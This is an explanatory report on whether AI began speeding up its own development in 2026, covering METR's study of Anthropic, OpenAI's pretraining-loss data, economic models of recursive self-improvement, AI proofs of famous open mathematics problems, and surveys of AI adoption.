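In April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) considered whether it marked a new trend. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Todd wrote, Mythos appeared to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months, which would put it nearly four months ahead of trend. But outsiders who estimated its score on Epoch AI's index thought it was on trend. A reader objected that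 both results came from the same Anthropic data. Both results could still be right, since a model can be far above its own company's trend and on the trend for the whole field.

Some readers converted the step into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks could measure at the time. Even in November, the best public models reached at most 27 hours, so the 87-hour estimate was probably much too high.

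Todd noted that an unusually large amount of training compute might explain the step, in which case it would be a jump in the trend line without a change in its slope.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

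Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. When code is easy to produce, people also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

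METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research the extra code represents. Assuming each line is as good as before, he found that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. He described this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Taken literally, this means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every employee could work four hours in the time of one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely and offers a guess of about 1.55 times. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic survey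 to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

Tests with a fixed goal show larger gains. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gains depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. On the heavily optimised program in METR's spending test, the best model gained only about 1.5%.

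Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This suggests that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when they had chosen badly.

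In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

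### METR's study of Anthropic

These figures describe parts of the research, and a company can speed up many parts without making its models improve any faster. METR examined the overall rate of improvement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

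METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In the year from October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

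The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, starting just before the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. The new rate is about double a rate that was already fast for the field, although METR warned that Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow during that period.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If the overall rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have multiplied the rate by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

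That multiplier, not the doubling, can be compared with the speeds of total progress in *AI 2027*, which rise from 1.25 in early 2026 to 2 in January 2027. Zvi considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario, but a factor of 1.7 in October 2026 is closer to on schedule.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. If half of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only 1.85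 times as fast.

Interviewees told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and rarely made important contributions on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

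### The evidence Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should on such an important question. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

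An earlier disclosure shows how much the missing detail can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a statement that the overall speedup might plausibly have been more than twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

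### Models the public has not seen

The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. As Zvi notes, someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three more models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These moved further ahead of the old trend, which suggests that the rate of progress had increased. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times from public models alone, and including the internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9.

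The jump may also have been real. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits it well. The slope would still have changed, but by less than a single bend without a jump implies.

Faster progress also widens the gap between a company's internal models and the ones the public can use, even if the release delay stays the same. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a company releases models three months after finishing them, its public models are now more than seven points behind its internal ones, compared with under four at the earlier rate.

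### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training. The last column of the table converts each loss into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token.

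| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out one internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

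The sevenfold figure makes the change look more unusual than it was, because the earlier slope averages a quick fall and a long stall. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart, and then hardly changed until GPT-5.2. The pace in 2026 was about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an online post, offered a simple explanation, in which OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully. Then, in about March 2026, a model codenamed Spud brought two years of research together, and the company scaled up quickly from there. The post doesn't claim this explanation is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to do better.

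A rough calculation suggests that much of the fall in loss in 2026 made up for the stall before it. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies that loss falls by about 4% a year when compute grows steadily. At that rate, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would have reached about 0.79 by the autumn of 2026, not far from the 0.76 of the model that did so well at mathematics. The match is only approximate, because the formula comes from models trained on other text.

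OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This makes the loss record weaker evidence for self-improvement than METR's study of Anthropic. Pachocki does think it is conceivable that AI will make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, because progress in mathematics came that way.

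It is also hard to tell how much ability a given fall in loss represents. Some of the loss comes from unpredictability in the code itself, and nobody knows how much. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss if a perfect predictor would score 0.5, but 71% if it would score 0.7. According to Zvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

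The loss also broke from its trend much more sharply than the broader indices of ability did. METR researchers offered a hypothesis for this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and pretraining loss doesn't measure this. Ability could therefore rise steadily while the main source of improvement shifts from longer reasoning to better prediction.

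### When feedback runs away

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping somewhat with AI research to AI doing all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, avoids using the phrase as a technical term. In a note for METR, the two METR researchers explain that what matters is whether better models speed up research enough to sustain an acceleration.

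Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a condition for this. The model starts with the level of AI technology, A, and the amount of research done per year, R:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling R produces less than twice the progress. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ/A^β. If R stays the same, this rate falls as A rises, because each percentage point of improvement takes more research than the last.

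Growth can therefore speed up only if better AI increases R. To test whether software alone could do that, Tadepalli holds constant the number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI researchers. Better technology can then help by making AI more *efficient*, so that the same computers do more research on tasks AI can already perform. It can also make AI more *capable*, so that AI can perform a larger share of the tasks.

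We start with efficiency and assume that AI can do all the research and that no work is duplicated. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The table uses Tadepalli's own central estimate of r and two published estimates that Tadepalli lists, one from computer chess and one from language models. In each case, the first doubling of total research takes 12 months.

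| | r = 0.83 (chess) | r = 1.07 (Tadepalli) | r = 1.89 (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.5 months | 11.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Third | 15.2 months | 10.9 months | 3.5 months |
| Fourth | 17.1 months | 10.4 months | 1.9 months |
| All later doublings finished by | never | year 21 | month 26 |

In the chess case, the first doubling makes AI researchers 1.78 times as efficient (2^0.83). The second requires twice as much research, so it takes 2/1.78, or 1.125 times as long. Progress continues but keeps slowing down. With the estimate for language models, the first doubling makes researchers 3.7 times as efficient, so the second takes only 54% as long. The intervals keep shrinking, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 26 months. Something would stop the process before then, but many doublings could happen first.

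The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. Yudkowsky and Hanson lacked this number in 2008. Crossing the threshold is not enough for a sudden takeoff. At r = 1.07, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the fourth still takes more than ten months.

Capability adds a second condition, because tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can perform a share α of the tasks, total research can't exceed

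L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

however efficient AI becomes. L is the research that people could do without AI, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, so AI that can do half the tasks at most doubles the total and AI that can do 90% raises it at most tenfold. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limits are about six times and 370 times. A runaway needs this ceiling to rise fast enough too, so the ceiling must also at least double each time total research doubles, and somewhat more than double for growth to accelerate.

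Tadepalli estimates both conditions from recent trends. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives the ratio of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, in which each doubling of the horizon puts roughly 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. This gives a ratio of 3.45. Both ratios are above 1, but their 95% intervals extend below it, from 0.45 to 2.52 for the first and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the second. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs.

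Tadepalli points out that this isn't a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the estimates are too noisy and come from past development. The capability figure also assumes that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tests and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. A weaker trend in real research would lower that figure, but it has more room to fall than the efficiency figure, which has almost none. Better data on efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined.

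The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train AI systems and run experiments. An AI researcher can test ideas only as fast as the available chips allow. The METR economists list computing power among several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, along with data and the possibility that AI systems improve at AI research more than at anything else, but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. METR's team at Anthropic saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in its conclusion.

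### More spending, or catching up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have suggested that increases in spending and other inputs could explain the faster progress. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments or running AI agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, since it is an added input and also a way for AI to speed up its own development.

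In Tadepalli's model, laboratories have to keep expanding their research just to maintain a steady rate of progress, because ideas get harder to find. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year at the old rate of progress, sustaining twice that rate without help from AI would require about 5.6-fold growth a year. METR likewise thought that a marked acceleration would need a remarkable increase in other inputs. A one-off increase in research is easier to imagine, and one year of data can't rule it out. A company that suddenly doubled its research above the earlier trend could double its rate of progress at first, but the effect would then fade.

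Anthropic may also have been regaining ground it had lost to its rivals, which would make its progress seem to accelerate even if the field moved at a constant rate. Anthropic held the record on Epoch AI's index in February 2024, just before METR's baseline period, but Google held it in November 2025, just after that period. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggested either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

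Totals can also overstate acceleration. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total would grow faster even if neither company's growth sped up.

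Catching up can't easily explain everything, since the 1.4-fold figure is still an acceleration. But that figure mainly covers tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much.

### Forecasts after the study

METR's result surprised many people who follow these questions. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

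On 10 November, five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. All its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the new forecasts and METR's study should not count as independent evidence.

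The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for such a slowdown on 12 September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

Even if METR's time horizons keep growing at the present rate, AI is about two and a half years from 80% reliability on tasks that take a person one working year. AI could replace the best researchers sooner only if a much shorter horizon is enough, or if it speeds up its own development considerably more than it had by October 2026.

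## Autumn 2026: famous open problems solved by AI

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These results are the clearest candidates for a jump in capabilities, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on a benchmark's scale, and mathematicians had agreed that these questions were hard long before any AI attempted them.

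### From sums to open problems

Language models were once weak at mathematics. Small versions of GPT-3 could not add three-digit numbers, and the best score in 2021 on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9%. By 2025, leading models had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

Research was harder for AI. In September 2025, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper, though it could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). That November, Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for nearly 30 years. UDN's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025) reports that the system had solved a weaker version of the problem. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's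 problems, found the solution short and fairly easy.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI had not yet produced a world-beating result, although some of its results matched discoveries in professional journals. On 20 May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Around the start of August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten more open problems. The solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI had also tried to solve other major problems and failed.

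### Five results in eleven weeks

**Navier–Stokes, 8 September.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI proved that it does not, because a smooth force can create a vortex whose speed becomes infinite in finite time.

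The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the model attempt all six unsolved Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. As many as 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

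The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year using AI to work on closely related problems. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began only after hearing about their work, and OpenAI denied having seen any of it before its release. In a statement quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*, Buckmaster credited the basic idea of his own approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

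**The Unique Games Conjecture, 6 October.** This conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. OpenAI released its proof, with a Lean version, among 722 manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. *Mathspocalypse now* (The Week, 2026) reports that only 127 of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check.

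**The Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October.** The problem 3-SAT asks whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the answers. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n answers, where c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly: if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to n/2 until about 10^77. The refutation therefore has little direct use for solving real instances.

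OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic released its own refutation. Within days, two researchers posted simpler proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the hypothesis "toast" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

**The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November.** Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about six weeks. He suggested combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

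The Lean proof ran to 17 million lines. The next day, specialists from the Lean community verified it with several independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matched Riemann's. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Anthropic has since cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

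**VP ≠ VNP, 23 November.** For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Anthropic, followed later that day by OpenAI, proved that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the length of such a sequence for an n-by-n table as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)). If the hidden constant is 1, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). That power keeps growing with n, so the bound eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

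Two independent programs checked Anthropic's proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports the company's warning that no human mathematician had checked it. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the paper's claim.

### How many years of progress?

It is tempting to apply AI Impacts' unit, years of progress at the previous rate, to the ages of these problems.

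| Problem | Open since | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | 92 years |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 24 years |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | 27 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 years |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 47 years |

The ages add up to 357 years, but that total means very little. The years overlap because mathematicians worked on the problems at the same time. A problem's age is also a poor guide to how much longer people would have needed to solve it without AI. When Alpöge announced his proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 940-page draft of a different one, written without AI. Masullo said his draft was far from ready, but if he had completed a correct proof in 2028, AI would have brought the solution forward by two years rather than 167.

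Counting Millennium problems is a little better as a measure. People solved one in 26 years, and AI then solved two in eleven weeks. At the old rate, two would have taken 52 years, but a single solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If solutions arrive at random, one in 26 years is compatible with anything from about one every five years to one every thousand, so people could have needed anywhere from about nine to 2,000 years to solve two more.

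The method works best on a quantity with a long record. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians had lowered the exponent ω to 2.807 in 1969, 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024. One of OpenAI's October papers reduced it to 2.25. That is nearly 1,000 years of progress at the pace since 1990, or about 15 years at the average pace since 1969. Subtracting the two years since the last record from the smaller figure leaves about 13, which is still above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. According to Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI has since proved that no method using only arithmetic operations can do better, so the series has ended.

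These calculations are strong evidence that the pace of mathematics jumped from the one people had set earlier. They don't show that AI's own ability jumped, because AI had hardly any track record in research mathematics before 2025.

### A threshold on a rising curve

AI's ability could have risen smoothly until it reached the level that famous problems require. The p^n arithmetic behind sudden gains on benchmarks also applies here. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and 10,000 agents try independently.

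| p | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 in 590 million | 0.002% |
| 98.5% | 1 in 3.7 million | 0.3% |
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | 35% |
| 99.5% | 1 in 150 | almost certain |

A gain of one and a half percentage points makes a hopeless problem almost certain to be solved. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents share ideas and correct mistakes. But they show why a checker matters so much, since 10,000 attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right.

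Some of the evidence fits this account. Less than a year passed between the easy Erdős problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but there were several intermediate steps. On 6 October, OpenAI had proved the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. After Astra's ten results in August, people found that two models already available could prove one of them in an ordinary chat. Part of that month's apparent jump therefore came from someone finally giving a model the problem.

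OpenAI also used far more computing. It put about 1,000 times as much into Navier–Stokes as into its earlier mathematical results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*. But extra computing can't explain the hundreds of results in October that took only three hours of computing each. The models had improved too, and the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from early 2026 suggests that they were improving faster than before. Most likely, their progress had already sped up when they crossed the threshold for solving such problems.

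Almost nobody predicted the timing. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Alien proofs and familiar ideas

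In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes 6 October as one of the biggest days in mathematical history. He lists a dozen results from that day, any of which could have been the result of the year in some area, and says that almost none of the proofs seemed to be understood by any human yet. He also quotes texts from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. On the night OpenAI released its proof of the conjecture, she called the paper's central construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

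Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found more familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, he says it uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. The proof still shocked him, and he considered the full Riemann proof several orders of magnitude more shocking. A model can evidently make a lot of progress by combining known ideas at a scale no person can manage, though the Unique Games proof suggests it can also invent strange new ones.

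The results also changed how much weight experts give to past failures to solve a problem. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) published a two-year-old draft about why people believed that certain problems had no faster algorithm. The first reason was that many people had looked for one and failed, though the draft acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He expected AI to take over most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

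### What is still open, and what a computer can check

Four Millennium problems remain at least partly open. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson lowered his confidence that the answer is no from 97% to 95% after the refutation in October, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI has partial results on two others, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

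The Yang–Mills problem concerns the equations behind particle physics. OpenAI has announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, but not a proof that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) criticised the company for announcing this without releasing the details.

AI may do so well in mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* argues that AI's ability depends heavily on whether a question has an easily quantifiable correct answer. Mathematics is the extreme case of a field with such answers. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

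Yudkowsky accepts the premise but finds it alarming. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. This is plausible for speeding up training code, because a computer can time it. It is less convincing for choosing research questions, because a bad choice may take months to show. The proofs in most of OpenAI's October papers had no machine check. Such proofs can still be useful, but those papers are the most likely to contain undiscovered errors.

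## 2022 to 2026: how fast people, firms and the economy changed

Most people know AI through chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. It has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, and customer spending on it is growing rapidly. But most people who use AI at work use it for a small part of their jobs, and economists disagree about whether it has raised productivity noticeably.

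### From launch to a billion users

Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) gives the share of American adults who say they use ChatGPT.

| Year | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 19% |

Use went from nothing to 18% within a year of the launch and has climbed since. (Pew changed its question in 2026 to ask about other chatbots too, so the last step is less certain than the others.)

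*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use any kind of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That is a rise of about ten percentage points a year, and no single quarter added more than four. Over the same period, the models went from doing tasks that take people minutes to doing tasks that take them hours, but growth in the share of people using them did not speed up to match. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the same surveys, gives 60.8% for August 2026, so growth may have paused over the summer.

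Other surveys give different results. According to PPC Land (2026), Edison Research found that weekly use among American adults rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May. Bick and colleagues found that only 62% used AI at all that spring. Edison's May figure should be the lower of the two, because it counts only weekly users and its sample includes people over 64, who use AI less. Part of the difference may come from what people count as using AI, now that it is built into search engines and phones.

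### At the same age as the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared AI with older technologies by measuring adoption from each one's first mass-market product. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports their finding that nearly 40% of working-age Americans used AI after two years, a level the internet took about five years to reach and the personal computer about twelve. The researchers' later series puts AI use at 45% at the two-year mark. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reports that the internet had reached 20% after two years and the computer after three.

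At first, AI spread at work only as fast as the computer had. But by August 2026, according to Harvard's tracker, it had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the computer took. Counting from ChatGPT's launch, that is roughly three and a half years instead of ten or eleven.

This comparison favors AI because computers and internet connections cost more and needed more infrastructure, as The Decoder points out. A family that wanted a computer in the 1980s had to buy one, but in 2022 anyone with a phone could open a free chatbot account in a minute. AI could spread quickly because it relied on computers and the internet, which had already spread more slowly. Few people bought a computer without meaning to use it, whereas someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe can truthfully tell a survey that they use AI.

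AI's lead over the internet also depends on the starting date. Counted from GPT-3's release in 2020, AI took about four years to reach 40% adoption, not far from the internet's five. ChatGPT's release is the more sensible starting point because GPT-3 was hardly a consumer product, but a lead this sensitive to the starting date is only a rough measure. The comparison does show that AI met little resistance from consumers, though it is much weaker evidence of how much they depend on it.

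### What counts as using AI at work

Estimates of AI use at work vary far more than estimates of public use. The table shows results from autumn and early winter 2025. Most are from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the Gallup figures are from The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*.

| Survey | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
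| Census Bureau, September | Firms using AI "in producing goods or services" | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, December | Firms using AI "in any of its business functions" | 18% |
| Bick and colleagues, November | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Gallup, autumn | Employees using AI at least a few times a year | nearly half |
| Gallup, autumn | Employees using AI daily | 12% |
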